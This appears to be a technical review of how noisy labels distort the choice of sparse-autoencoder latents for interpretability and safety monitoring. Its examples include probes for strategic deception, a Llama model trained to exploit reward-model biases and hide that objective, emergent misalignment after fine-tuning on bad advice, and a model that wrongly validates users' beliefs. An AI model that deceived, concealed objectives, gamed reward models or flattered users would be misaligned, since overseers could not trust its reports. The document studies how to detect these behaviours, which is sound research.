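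To test this, Jayabahu wrote prompts that required the model to work out the bit, for example by comparing the lengths of two queues. In Gemma-2-9B instructed to deceive, the probe trained on both kinds of trial stayed at chance through layer 16, then rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, but no model in this version reliably deceived rivals. When a probe from the first game was applied to a reward-trained model in the second, its score fell to 0.282, so it had not found a general direction for truth. The remedy also requires labelled examples of deception, which are the examples a developer is least likely to have.

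### Pairs that differ in one attribute

A more general way to separate properties is to build pairs of inputs that differ only in the attribute of interest. Whatever the two inputs in a pair share cancels in the subtraction, including topics and styles that nobody recorded.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, did this for images. They had an image-editing model change one attribute of a photographed bird, such as a solid breast to a spotted one, or remove one kind of object from a scene. This gave 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of scenes. For each attribute they had already selected the latents whose activity best matched human annotations of ordinary photographs. They then measured whether these latents responded to the edit, using

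response = (change in the share of images with an active latent for the added attribute) − (the same change for the removed attribute).

If the share of images in which "spotted" latents are active rises from 30% to 70%, and the share for "solid" latents falls from 60% to 40%, the response is 0.4 − (−0.2) = 0.6. The edits to scenes only remove objects, so the first term is zero for them.

SAEs that matched the labels better sometimes responded less well to edits. In TopK SAEs trained on activations from the image model CLIP, the match with bird annotations improved as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. For birds, two other types of SAE did not show this pattern, and the two measures were positively correlated across all the SAEs. For scenes, the correlation was near zero when Klotz and colleagues allowed up to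 three latents per object and negative when they allowed one. A larger dictionary offers more latents that happen to correlate with an attribute in ordinary photographs, perhaps because they respond to a background or to a species that usually has it.

Such pairs are hard to make. Of 2,504 edited scenes that passed an automatic check, the researchers rejected 36% by hand, mostly because part of the object remained. Of the bird pairs, they inspected only those the automatic check had flagged, and in a blind test on a sample of the rest they rejected 11%. Every SAE was tested on the same pairs, so bad edits alone can't explain why the response falls as the dictionary grows.

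Text pairs can differ in exactly one word, as the ally and rival prompts do. However, swapping "living room" for "office" can't distinguish a latent that tracks the idea of a living room from one that tracks the English phrase. Telling them apart takes a second set of pairs that expresses the same idea in different words, for instance in French.

### Why deception is hard to label

For some concepts, nobody can say with confidence which example in a pair is positive. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that this is true of strategic deception, in which an AI system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. Whether a reply counts as deceptive depends on the model's beliefs and goals, and a transcript isn't enough to establish either.

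A strategy can be hard to tell from a reflex. A stick insect misleads predators without doing anything, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has led to the garden before. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a guess about what the opponent will think. A model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice is probably more like the dog. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model trained under a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality, which learned to describe loan applicants from disfavoured countries more critically. The model might be concealing its reasons, or it might only have acquired a habit of wording. Finding out requires varying the situation, especially what the other party knows, and checking whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

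A label for lying may also track role-play, because researchers often obtain lies by placing a model in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a store of classified documents, and the President asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach and described its own posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts the reply as dishonest, but the model may have been speaking a character's lines, as an actor does, without trying to deceive the user. When Smith and colleagues asked several models whether such prompts were likely to occur in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly found them implausible. When asked who would write them, Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher.

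Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Many datasets establish a model's belief in one context and count a contradiction in another as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning and stopped only when faced with strong evidence or prompts resembling a jailbreak. This persistence disappeared when it was instructed to "pretend" to be Qwen. If the first instruction really changed the model's belief, "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake, and a latent selected by labelling it a lie would track something other than lying.

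In each case the positive group contains a third kind of text, which may make up most of the group. If every deceptive example is also role-play and no honest example is, the comparison can't separate deception from role-play. Adding examples of honest characters in equally fictional scenes to the negative group would remove that difference between the groups, but it wouldn't show that the remaining difference reflects an intention to deceive.

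Smith and colleagues consider five ways around these problems. The first is to label statements that the model believes to be false, rather than deception. These are easier to elicit, but the label still depends on what the model believes. The model can also say false things by reflex, as part of a story, or because the prompt has led it to believe them.

The second is to label a reply deceptive if the model's written reasoning includes a stated intention to deceive. The label is usually clear when the reasoning is explicit. But all deceptive replies without such a statement go into the honest group, and a latent for words about deceiving will fit the labels as well as a latent for deceiving. A more capable model may also not need to write such plans down, or may avoid doing so.

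A third option is to train a model so that its beliefs are known. Developers can fine-tune it on invented documents that present a false claim as true, then train it to deny that claim. They still have to check that the model adopted the belief. In earlier work by other researchers it sometimes didn't, especially when the claim was implausible. Checking also gets harder as the model gets better at hiding the belief, because less of its behaviour reveals it. Fine-tuning a model directly on lies may only teach it to repeat them automatically.

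The fourth is to study deception that arises without prompting. A model that works as an agent takes actions, and an action can contradict what the model says in a way that another sentence can't. But natural cases have more possible explanations than constructed ones. When they wrote in 2025, Smith and colleagues thought it quite possible that current models never deceived strategically in such settings. (Jayabahu's more recent paper treats deception learned from rewards in commercial training as documented.)

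The last approach is to train the detector on simple cases and hope that it also works on serious ones. Smith and colleagues object that without some trustworthy examples of strategic deception, nobody can check whether it does, and a developer would want that check before halting a deployment because the detector fired. They don't claim that the approach will fail.

Jayabahu quantifies the error in a common shortcut, labelling each reply by whether the model was told to be honest or deceptive. If the model lies at rate h when told to be honest and rate d when told to be deceptive, and the groups are equally large, the label matches the model's behaviour in ½[(1 − h) + d] of cases. With h = 5% and d = 65%, that is 80%, and 35% of the "deceptive" group consists of truthful replies. These errors are systematic, because every reply in the group was produced under the same instruction. In one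 control, Jayabahu inserted replies that made no claim about the bit, and probes could still distinguish the two instructions. A high AUROC on such labels therefore doesn't show that a probe detects lies.

### Forty-three latents for concealment

A test by an independent researcher shows how such labels affect a list of latents. The model was a version of Llama 3.3 70B that its developers had trained to exploit biases in reward models (the models that score answers during training) and to conceal that objective. The researcher used a public dataset of 3,573 prompts, each with one reply that conceals the objective and one that confesses it. The researcher ran each reply through the model without its prompt, averaged the layer 50 activations over the tokens, encoded the average with an SAE of 65,536 latents, and compared the two groups. According to the write-up, 43 latents passed a Bonferroni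 correction, and all were more active on the concealing replies.

The researcher looked at the texts that most strongly activated two of the latents. Latent 6725 responded to stock self-descriptions such as "As an AI language model", and latent 53054 to replies that open by praising the question. These phrases serve to change the subject in concealing replies and are less needed in confessions. The two replies in a pair share a prompt but differ in nearly everything else, so the comparison can't separate concealment from its usual wording.

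A control with the original Llama supports this reading. That model never had the extra training and had no objective of its own to conceal when it processed the same replies. The table shows the mean differences in both models.

| Latent | Model trained to conceal | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| 53054 | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 6725 | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 33404 | 0.0168 | about 0 |
| 57634 (did not pass the correction) | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

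Half of the difference for latent 53054 exists without any training to conceal, and latent 57634 separates the replies better in the original model. The differences for latents 6725 and 33404 appear almost entirely after the training, so they could reflect concealment. They might also reflect familiarity with the texts, because the dataset marks the concealing replies as the ones to prefer, which suggests that the model was trained on them. In either case, the model was processing finished replies, not generating replies in which it could conceal something.

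The statistics don't quite match their description. The threshold is correct, since 0.05/65,536 is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷. But the write-up describes paired t-tests, while the published code runs unpaired ones, which are probably more cautious here because replies to the same prompt tend to be alike. The code also counts latents that differ in either direction, so the total of 43 may include some that were less active during concealment. Latent 4028, one of the five that the write-up lists as passing, has a p-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the threshold.

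Only 54 latents had p-values below 0.001, fewer than the roughly 66 expected by chance if all 65,536 were active and unrelated to the labels. Most of the 65,536 were probably never active in this test. Averaging before encoding tends to leave a latent inactive if it responds to only a few tokens, and a latent for the moment of concealment could well be one of these.

The strongest differences are still unlikely to be due to chance. Latent 6725, for example, has a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁰. But it has not been tested on honest replies full of stock phrases and concealing replies without them. Choosing latents by searching their descriptions for the word "deception" would avoid the labels, but it depends on the descriptions being right.

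### Lie detection in people

Research on human lies has faced the same labelling problem for longer. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 25 years of attempts to detect lies from people's words by computer, and puts the average accuracy at 74.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Only 12.46% of the 289 reports used statements whose truth the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of an object or a video. In the most common design, used in 38% of reports, researchers told people to lie or tell the truth and assumed that they complied. But people told to lie often borrow from true memories, and people told to be truthful sometimes add false details.

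If such errors were random, they would lower the measured accuracy. In the meta-analysis, however, accuracy was higher with unverifiable labels of this kind (87.9%) than with verifiable ones (82.2%). (Both figures are above the overall average because the model that produced them also accounts for unequal group sizes and other features of the studies.) Loconte and colleagues suggest that experimental assignment may separate the groups more cleanly. That would be consistent with classifiers partly detecting the assignment, for example because people given different instructions write about different things. But the comparison is between different studies, so the labels may not be the cause of the gap.

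Accuracy was 5.2 points lower with labels that researchers inferred from plausible evidence, such as court verdicts, than with verifiable labels. For labels based on weak evidence, such as readers' impressions, the model's estimated accuracy is 12.8%, far below chance. Loconte and colleagues advise caution with that figure because nearly all of those studies used material found online, and the model can't separate the effect of weak labels from that of online material.

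The most reused datasets in the field, which appear in a quarter of the reports, combine real reviews from TripAdvisor with fake ones written by paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The deception labels therefore also identify which website each review came from, so a classifier that recognises how paid workers write will appear to detect deception. Across the field, accuracy was 4.7 points lower when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset than when they cross-validated it on its original one, and they had tested only 24% of the classifiers on a different dataset.

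## Missing labels, coarse labels and concepts spread over several features

### Positives in the comparison group

Many datasets mark only positives. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives the example of medical records, which list the diseases doctors have diagnosed but not the ones a patient doesn't have. A patient with no diabetes diagnosis may not have the disease, or may never have seen a doctor about it. Every label in the marked group is right, but the unmarked pool mixes true negatives with hidden positives. If a researcher uses the pool as the negative group, only that group is contaminated, so α is 0 and β is the share of hidden positives in the pool.

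Suppose 440 of 1,000 texts contain a concept and an annotator marks 200 of them. The other 240 stay among the 800 unmarked texts, so β is 0.3. If the 200 are a random sample of the 440, every latent's mean difference shrinks to 0.7 times its true value. The ranking doesn't change, but the comparison needs about twice as much data (1/0.7² = 2.04). Even a latent that detects the concept perfectly has an AUROC of only 0.85, because it gives the hidden positives the same score as the marked texts.

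Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, use the same factor to check whether a classifier treats two groups alike when some people conceal which group they belong to. If the rules allow a difference of 0.10 between the true groups, the limit for the observed groups must be 0.07.

Missing labels do little harm when the concept is rare. If 100 of 10,000 texts contain it and the annotator marks only 10, the 90 missed texts make up 0.9% of the unmarked texts, and the factor is 0.991. Texts wrongly marked as containing the concept do the most damage when it is rare.

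Counting unmarked examples as negatives can change how mutual information ranks features, although Bekker and Davis write that the order stays the same. Suppose half of all texts are positive and the annotator marks a random half of the positives. One latent is active on 55% of positives and no negatives, and another is active on all positives and half of the negatives. With the true labels, the first has more mutual information (0.35 bits against 0.31). With the annotator's marks, the second has more (0.12 against 0.08). The first latent had no false positives under the true labels, but its correct activations on unmarked positives now count as false positives.

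### When the marked positives are the obvious ones

The factor of 0.7 holds only if the annotator marks positives at random. Bekker and Davis point out that whether a sick person sees a doctor depends on income and symptom severity. *PU classification under Non-SCAR* (2026) notes that very active users are more likely to have a label. A developer's collection of lies told by a model probably has a similar bias, because it contains the lies that somebody noticed.

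Let e be the chance that a particular positive gets a mark, and c the average of e over all positives. Bekker and Davis describe the marked group as the true positives reweighted by e/c. A latent's average in that group is therefore

μ₊ + Cov(e, z)/c,

where z is the latent's activation and the covariance is taken over true positives. A latent gains if it is more active on the kind of positive that gets marked.

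Suppose the 440 texts in the example above describe living rooms, and a keyword search marks the 200 that contain the phrase "living room". The other 240 mention only a sofa, a television and a rug. One latent is 1 when the phrase occurs, and another is 1 for any description of a living room.

| Latent | Average in marked group | Average in pool | Mean difference | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 1 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
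| Any description | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The better latent for the concept ranks second on both scores. Neither more data nor held-out texts from the same search will change this. The two latents would tie if the pool contained only true negatives, so the hidden positives cause the worse latent to rank first here.

Bekker and Davis also discuss a milder bias, in which positives that look more like negatives are marked less often and nothing else affects which positives are marked. Ranking texts by their chance of being marked then gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of being positive. This result, like Menon and colleagues' results on borderline errors, doesn't extend to single latents, whose ranking can still change.

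One remedy in their survey uses "spies". A researcher moves some marked positives into the pool, trains a classifier to separate the marked group from the pool, and keeps as negatives only the pool texts that score below every spy. This removes hidden positives that resemble the marked ones, but the sofa texts may well score below the spies and remain among the negatives. It can also remove true negatives that resemble positives, such as descriptions of bedrooms, which are needed to tell a latent for living rooms from one for homes in general. Reading a random sample of the pool is slower, but it gives an estimate of β and shows what kind of positive the search missed.

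### Text labels for concepts that occupy a few tokens

A label often applies to a whole text even though the concept appears in only a few tokens. Suppose a latent for the concept has the value 10 on 4 of a positive text's 200 tokens and 0 on the rest. Its average is 0.2 and its maximum is 10. Another latent responds to formal style and is, by chance, 0.5 higher on every token of the positive texts. If the researcher averages over tokens and ranks latents by mean difference, the style latent ranks first, with 0.5 against 0.2. If the researcher uses each text's maximum instead, the concept latent ranks first by a wide margin.

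This dilution changes only the scale of the latent's values, which doesn't affect AUROC or the standardised difference. Averaging separates the groups less well when the latent is also weakly active on other tokens. If that background activity makes the average vary between texts with a standard deviation of 0.2, the concept raises the average by one standard deviation, which gives an AUROC of about 0.76. The maximum still separates the groups perfectly as long as the background activity never reaches 10.

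Strong accidental activations have the reverse effect. If the latent has no background activity but jumps to 10 on a random 1% of tokens, about 87% of negative texts contain at least one such token, and the AUROC of the maximum falls to 0.57. The average has an AUROC of 0.97 because it in effect counts active tokens, and a positive text has about six while a negative text has about two. The average therefore suits latents with strong, rare accidental activations better than the maximum, which suits those with weak, widespread ones.

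Tyagi and Heimersheim test a compromise between the average and the maximum, a weighted average in which a token's weight grows exponentially with its value. Whether the result is closer to the ordinary average or to the maximum depends on the latent's scale. For a latent active on four of 200 tokens, the weighted average is 9.98 if the four active values are 10, which is close to the maximum. If they are 3, it is 0.87, which is much closer to the ordinary average of 0.06 than to the maximum.

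Experiments don't favour a single choice. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), the last token worked best for measuring environmental content, while the maximum worked best for social and governance content. Gallifant and colleagues found that keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token did better in some settings than their usual method, which uses every latent.

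### NExT-Guard

A text-level label doesn't tell a researcher which tokens carry the concept, but it may be enough to find latents that do. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, use this idea to stop a language model partway through an unsafe answer. Other safeguards of this kind, called streaming safeguards, usually learn from texts in which annotators have judged every token, which is expensive and subjective. Fang and colleagues need only texts labelled safe or unsafe as a whole:

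1. Run each text through a language model, encode the activations with an SAE, and take each latent's maximum over the tokens.
2. Score each latent by (μ_unsafe − μ_safe) / (σ_unsafe + σ_safe), its difference in averages divided by the sum of its standard deviations in the two groups.
3. Keep the 32 latents with the highest scores.
4. While a new text is being written, multiply each of these latents' values at the current token by its score, add up the results, and stop the text if the total exceeds a threshold.

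The score in step 2, a variant of the standardised mean difference, also ranks latent A (1.33) well above latent B (0.23) from the earlier example. Fang and colleagues report that correlation, mutual information and F1 gave very similar rankings.

The method was tested with Qwen3Guard-8B-Gen, a model trained to judge finished texts. Its average F1 was 90.8 on users' prompts and 84.3 on models' responses, the highest of any safeguard in the comparison. The table compares it with Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream, the best of the other streaming safeguards on responses.

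| Test set | NExT-Guard | Qwen3Guard-4B-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Aegis (prompts) | 88.9 | 74.3 |
| Aegis2.0 (prompts) | 84.0 | 79.1 |
| SimpleSafetyTests (prompts) | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| SafeRLHF (responses) | 88.8 | 63.7 |
| BeaverTails (responses) | 81.2 | 84.6 |
| Aegis2.0 (responses) | 82.9 | 82.7 |

NExT-Guard's whole advantage on responses comes from SafeRLHF, where none of the 14 rival safeguards scored above 63.7. This uniform gap suggests that SafeRLHF's labels use a different definition of "unsafe" from the one the rivals learned. NExT-Guard selects its latents using the training portions of existing safety datasets. If SafeRLHF was among them, part of the gain may come from matching its labelling conventions.

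These scores are also for whole texts, so they don't show that the selected latents respond to the right tokens. To check this, Fang and colleagues had people mark the unsafe tokens in 300 responses. NExT-Guard tended to intervene at about the same relative position as the first marked token, while two safeguards trained on token labels tended to intervene too early. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose responses in which the unsafe part was easy to locate. They also compared overall distributions of positions, which can match even if the safeguard is early on some responses and late on others.

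Layer choice made a large difference, with layer 18 scoring about 20 points higher than layer 9. Safety training mattered less, since latents from the middle and late layers of Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, reached an F1 of 80 to 85.

Fang and colleagues also tried to create token labels automatically. They labelled a token unsafe if it was in an unsafe text and activated one of the three best latents. They then trained a random forest on 10,000 latents to predict these labels. The results were slightly worse, with averages of 90.4 and 82.0.

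### Feature splitting

Even when every token is fully labelled, one concept may correspond to several latents. In feature splitting, a larger SAE divides a concept among narrower latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, where an SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

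If n latents are each active on a different 1/n of the positives and on none of the negatives, each has an AUROC of ½ + 1/(2n), which is 0.75 for two latents, 0.67 for three and 0.55 for ten. With more than five latents, none reaches the minimum of 0.6 that Ma and colleagues required, although together they detect the concept perfectly.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied splitting on a task with undisputed labels, the first letter of a word, using Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. In one SAE, the letter L is split between latent 7112, for words that begin with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657, for words that begin with a capital. Adding the second latent to a probe that used only the first raised its F1 by about 0.08, and each further latent added less than 0.01. The paper treats an increase in F1 of more than 0.03 as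 a sign of splitting.

A short list therefore includes both latents from this split, provided the labelled examples contain enough of both cases. If only 10% of the L-words have a capital, the second latent's AUROC is at most about 0.55, and it may be left off the list.

### Absorption

A general latent can also fail to activate on particular cases where a more specific latent activates instead, which Chanin and colleagues call feature absorption. In one SAE at layer 3, latent 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It is active on most such words and has an F1 of 0.81, but it is not active on "short". Latent 1085 is active on that word instead, and otherwise seems to activate only on variants of "short".

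Latent 1085 also carries information about the first letter. Its direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with a probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's similarity. But it is about five times as active on "short" as the main latent is on other S-words, so it contributes a similar amount of the S direction. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter. After the researchers removed the part of latent 1085 that lies along the probe's direction, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect.

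SAE training favours this arrangement because it needs fewer active latents. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ the direction for "short", so that the word "short" has the activation f₁ + f₂. An SAE with one latent for each direction needs both latents to reconstruct this activation. If the latent for "short" instead has the direction f₁ + f₂, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, and the "starts with S" latent can stay inactive.

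In a toy model by Chanin and colleagues, a general feature appeared in 25% of inputs and a specific one in 5%, only when the general one was also present. Without absorption, the two features' latent values sum to an average of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30 per input. Absorption reduces this to 0.25 while keeping the reconstruction perfect. An SAE trained with a penalty on that sum learned the absorbing solution. When the general feature's strength varied slightly, its latent stayed weakly active on the absorbed cases, at 0.22 instead of 1.00 in one example.

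Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, and more of it in SAEs with more latents or fewer active at once. Their absorption rate counts words that a probe classifies correctly but on which none of the main latents is active and one other latent clearly represents the feature instead. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates this kind of measure with a main latent that misses three of ten cases. If other latents represent the feature in all three, the absorption score is 30%. Chanin and colleagues think their figures are too low because the measure excludes cases where the main latent is weakly active or several other latents represent the feature together.

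More recent SAEs still have the problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) reports it in SAEs trained on images, including some designed to arrange concepts in a hierarchy. In some cases the general latent does not activate at all. The paper also describes a "soft" form, in which a latent for tennis would become less active as the one for tennis rackets becomes more active.

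Absorption barely lowers a latent's contrast score. A latent that is silent on 10% of positives and otherwise perfect has an AUROC of 0.95 and will rank near the top. Selecting more latents works when a feature is split, but it hardly helps with absorption. If "short" makes up one in a thousand of the labelled S-words, the latent for that word has an AUROC of 0.5005 and would never be selected. If the examples don't include "short" at all, the main latent appears to have no gap on that word. A probe on the model's own activations avoids this problem, and no SAE latent in these tests matched the probe.

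Absorption also matters when researchers use latents to find wrong labels, as Kantamneni and colleagues did with CoLA. A latent that is inactive on an example labelled positive is weaker evidence of a wrong label than one that is active on an example labelled negative, because another latent may have absorbed the positive example.

### Concepts with many values

Some concepts have many values, such as the days of the week or the countries of the world. In *MAXBENCH*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) tested whether a group of selected latents can represent such concepts. They used six concepts (animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years) and four language models. For each value, they generated 100 sentences ending with it, such as one about the Great Pyramid of Giza that ends with "Egypt", and recorded the activations just before the last word.

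They ranked SAE latents by how well their activity correlated with a yes-or-no label, such as "animal" or "not animal", and kept between 1 and 16. They then steered the model with random combinations of these latents' directions while it answered unrelated requests. They scored the outputs for concept, fluency and instruction-following, as in *AxBench*, and added a diversity score for how many different values appeared. Each score runs from 0 to 2, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the four. The table shows results for Gemma-3-1B.

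| Method | Concept | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE latents | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| Single difference of means | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Random points around the concept's average | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Several directions around the concept's average (five methods) | 1.50–1.64 | 1.49–1.55 | 1.54–1.59 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Using several latents thus gave no more variety than a single direction. One possible reason is that a ranking of single latents can select several that cover the same animals and miss others. For days of the week, the selected latents scored between 0.54 and 1.40 across the four models, while the five best methods in the table scored between 1.70 and 1.84. (In the larger models, simply asking for the concept in the prompt beat all the steering methods on average.)

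However, much of the gap comes from where the random combinations are centred. The five methods start from the average activation of the concept's examples, while the SAE's combinations start from zero. The five methods did worse when Appapogu and colleagues centred them at zero, and in Gemma-3-1B even random points around the average beat the selected latents. Those random points did much worse in the other three models, so the directions matter there too. Because of this difference in centring, and because the benchmark measures steering rather than detection, the low score doesn't show that the latents themselves miss most of the concept.

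Appapogu and colleagues left some values out of the labelled examples to see whether steering would still produce them. In Gemma-3-1B, the selected latents produced about 36 mentions of animals that weren't in the examples, compared with 60 to 72 for the five best methods. A researcher who wants a latent for every value could rank latents separately for each value, for example Monday against the other days. This should find narrow latents that rank too low when a single label covers the whole concept, but only for values that someone has thought to label.

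## Why a large activation difference need not mean a causal role

A researcher can rule out mislabelled examples by comparing a model before and after further training, because it is always known which version produced an activation. Both contamination rates are therefore zero. But the label shows only whether the training had taken place, and training changes many things at once. The latents that change most may have little influence on the behaviour the researcher wants to explain.

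### Ranking latents by what fine-tuning changed

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used such a comparison to study emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model malicious in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers to 6,000 questions from a single field. After training on bad car maintenance advice, the model suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

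To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents, trained on the base model's activations at the middle layer:

1. Run the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts that tend to bring out the behaviour, average each latent over the tokens, and subtract the original model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
2. Rank the latents by this increase and keep the top 1,000.
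3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000 at the same strength, have a language model grade the answers, and keep the 40 latents that cause the most misalignment.
4. For each of the 40, find the strongest steering that leaves no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and keep the ten latents with the largest effect at that strength.

The first two steps rank latents by mean difference, with the two models as the groups. Wang and colleagues averaged the increase over nine fine-tuned models, eight trained on bad advice in different fields and one on insecure code. Averaging favours changes that the models share. A latent for car parts that rises by 9 in one model and not at all in the others has an average increase of 1.

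The table lists the final ten in order of their steering effect. The last column comes from a separate test described below.

| What the latent responds to | Rank by activation increase, 44 prompts | Rank by activation increase, fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic speech | 10 | 58 |
| Sarcastic bad advice | 89 | 73 |
| Satirical reported speech | 31 | 45 |
| Sarcastic characters in stories | 55 | 47 |
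| Mock advice that defies common sense | 340 | 795 |
| Fan fiction about popular franchises | 274 | below 1,000 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 573 |
| Stories that play things down | 249 | 322 |
| Scathing reviews | 269 | 316 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | below 1,000 |

None of the nine latents with the largest increases made the final ten. The top 16 included one of the ten, and the top 100 included four. The ranking was still useful because it reduced 2.1 million latents to a number that the researchers could feasibly steer with. But nobody tested the latents below rank 1,000, so some of them may steer the model just as strongly.

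To a first approximation, a latent's contribution to a change in behaviour is the change in its activation multiplied by how strongly the behaviour responds to it. Suppose fine-tuning raises a latent for car parts by 5 and a latent for contempt by 0.5. If each unit of the car-parts latent adds 0.1 percentage points to the rate of malicious answers and each unit of the contempt latent adds 20, the car-parts latent contributes 0.5 points and the contempt latent contributes 10. The mean difference measures only the change in activation, so the car-parts latent scores ten times higher.

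The toxic-speech latent has both a large activation difference and a causal role. Its average activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments. It responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and steering with it makes GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it from the misaligned models makes them less malicious. Steering the original model with it made the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset more likely, so strengthening it would directly help a model fit those answers during fine-tuning.

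Even when a latent has a causal role, its activation can rise without changing the graded behaviour. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect examples. The toxic-speech latent's activation rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were incorrect, but misaligned answers did not appear until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The latent could therefore be a useful early warning, but a rise in its activation does not establish that a model will misbehave on the test prompts.

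### Candidates from the fine-tuning data alone

The 44 prompts give the method an advantage, because an auditor who doesn't know what a model does wrong has no prompts that bring it out. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking using only 100 random examples from each of the nine fine-tuning datasets. The four latents with the strongest steering effects all stayed in the top 100, as the table shows, although the toxic-speech latent fell from 10th to 58th. Two of the ten latents dropped out of the top 1,000.

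This ranking needed no labels for misaligned answers, but the researchers already knew which ten latents to look for. An auditor without that knowledge would have to recognise the important latents among the first 100 from their descriptions, or steer with each one and grade the results, which requires some idea of what to grade. Wang and colleagues leave open how to do this second step without knowing the behaviour.

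They also describe their case as relatively easy. The misbehaviour was already known, a language model could grade it, and the fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so the relevant latents were likely to be among those that changed most. Ordinary post-training is longer and covers many subjects, so it would put more unrelated latents at the top of the list.

### Detecting a concept and producing it

A latent can respond reliably to a concept without making the model express it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, a 2025 paper on Gemma 2 models, gives each latent an input score for how well it matches the texts that activate it and an output score for its effect on what the model writes. Steering with a latent that had a high input score and a low output score barely affected the text, while a latent with the opposite scores steered well. Selecting latents by output score improved steering two- to threefold.

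Selection can also leave out latents that would help. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared latents' directions with those of trained probes and found close matches among latents that ranked low on the usual statistical scores. The paper proposes adding latents whose directions resemble those of the selected ones, weighting each by its similarity.

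### Estimating a latent's effect from gradients

Steering with every latent would take too long. A later paper, *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupré la Tour and Mossing, 2025), replaced the ranking by activation with an estimate of each latent's effect on the output. Dupré la Tour and Mossing estimate how much less likely a given completion, the text that a model writes after a prompt, would be if the latent's direction were at its usual level.

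Let a be the model's activation vector at one token of the prompt, ā the average activation vector over many other prompts, and dᵢ the decoder direction of latent i. The loss L is minus the logarithm of the completion's probability, so a less likely completion has a higher loss. The exact effect of the latent is

ΔLᵢ = L(with a·dᵢ replaced by ā·dᵢ) − L(unchanged).

Computing this requires running the model again for each of about two million latents. Attribution approximates it using the gradient g, which says how fast the loss changes as each number in a changes:

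δᵢ = −(g·dᵢ) × ((a − ā)·dᵢ).

The first factor measures how sensitive the completion is to the direction, and the second measures how far the activation is from average along it. A latent scores highly only if both factors are large. One gradient calculation is enough to score all the latents.

To isolate a behaviour, Dupré la Tour and Mossing take two completions of the same prompt, one with the behaviour and one without, and subtract their attributions. They average the difference over the prompt's tokens and over many pairs. For example, suppose the activation at one token is 2 above average along a latent's direction, and the gradient along that direction is −0.2 for the malicious completion and 0.1 for the harmless one. The attributions are 0.4 and −0.2, so the difference is 0.6. Returning the activation along that direction to its average would make the malicious completion about 1.8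 times less likely relative to the harmless one (e⁰·⁶ ≈ 1.8).

Both completions follow the same prompt in the same model, so the activations at the prompt's tokens are identical. A mean difference between the two groups over those tokens would be zero for every latent, so only the gradients can separate the groups.

### Two case studies of attribution

The first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information. Dupré la Tour and Mossing collected 35 pairs of misaligned and aligned completions and kept the 100 latents with the largest attribution differences. For comparison, they took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between this model and a separate aligned model. They then steered with each latent from the two lists, sampled new completions and had GPT-5 grade them.

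The second case used 148 pairs of completions and a model that sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could steer the model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

One latent, which Dupré la Tour and Mossing call "provocative", had the largest attribution difference in both studies. It also increased each behaviour in an aligned model more than any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. The texts that activate it most are long political arguments, which give little hint of either behaviour. But its direction promotes words such as "outrage" and "unacceptable", and steering with it produces aggressive and inflammatory answers.

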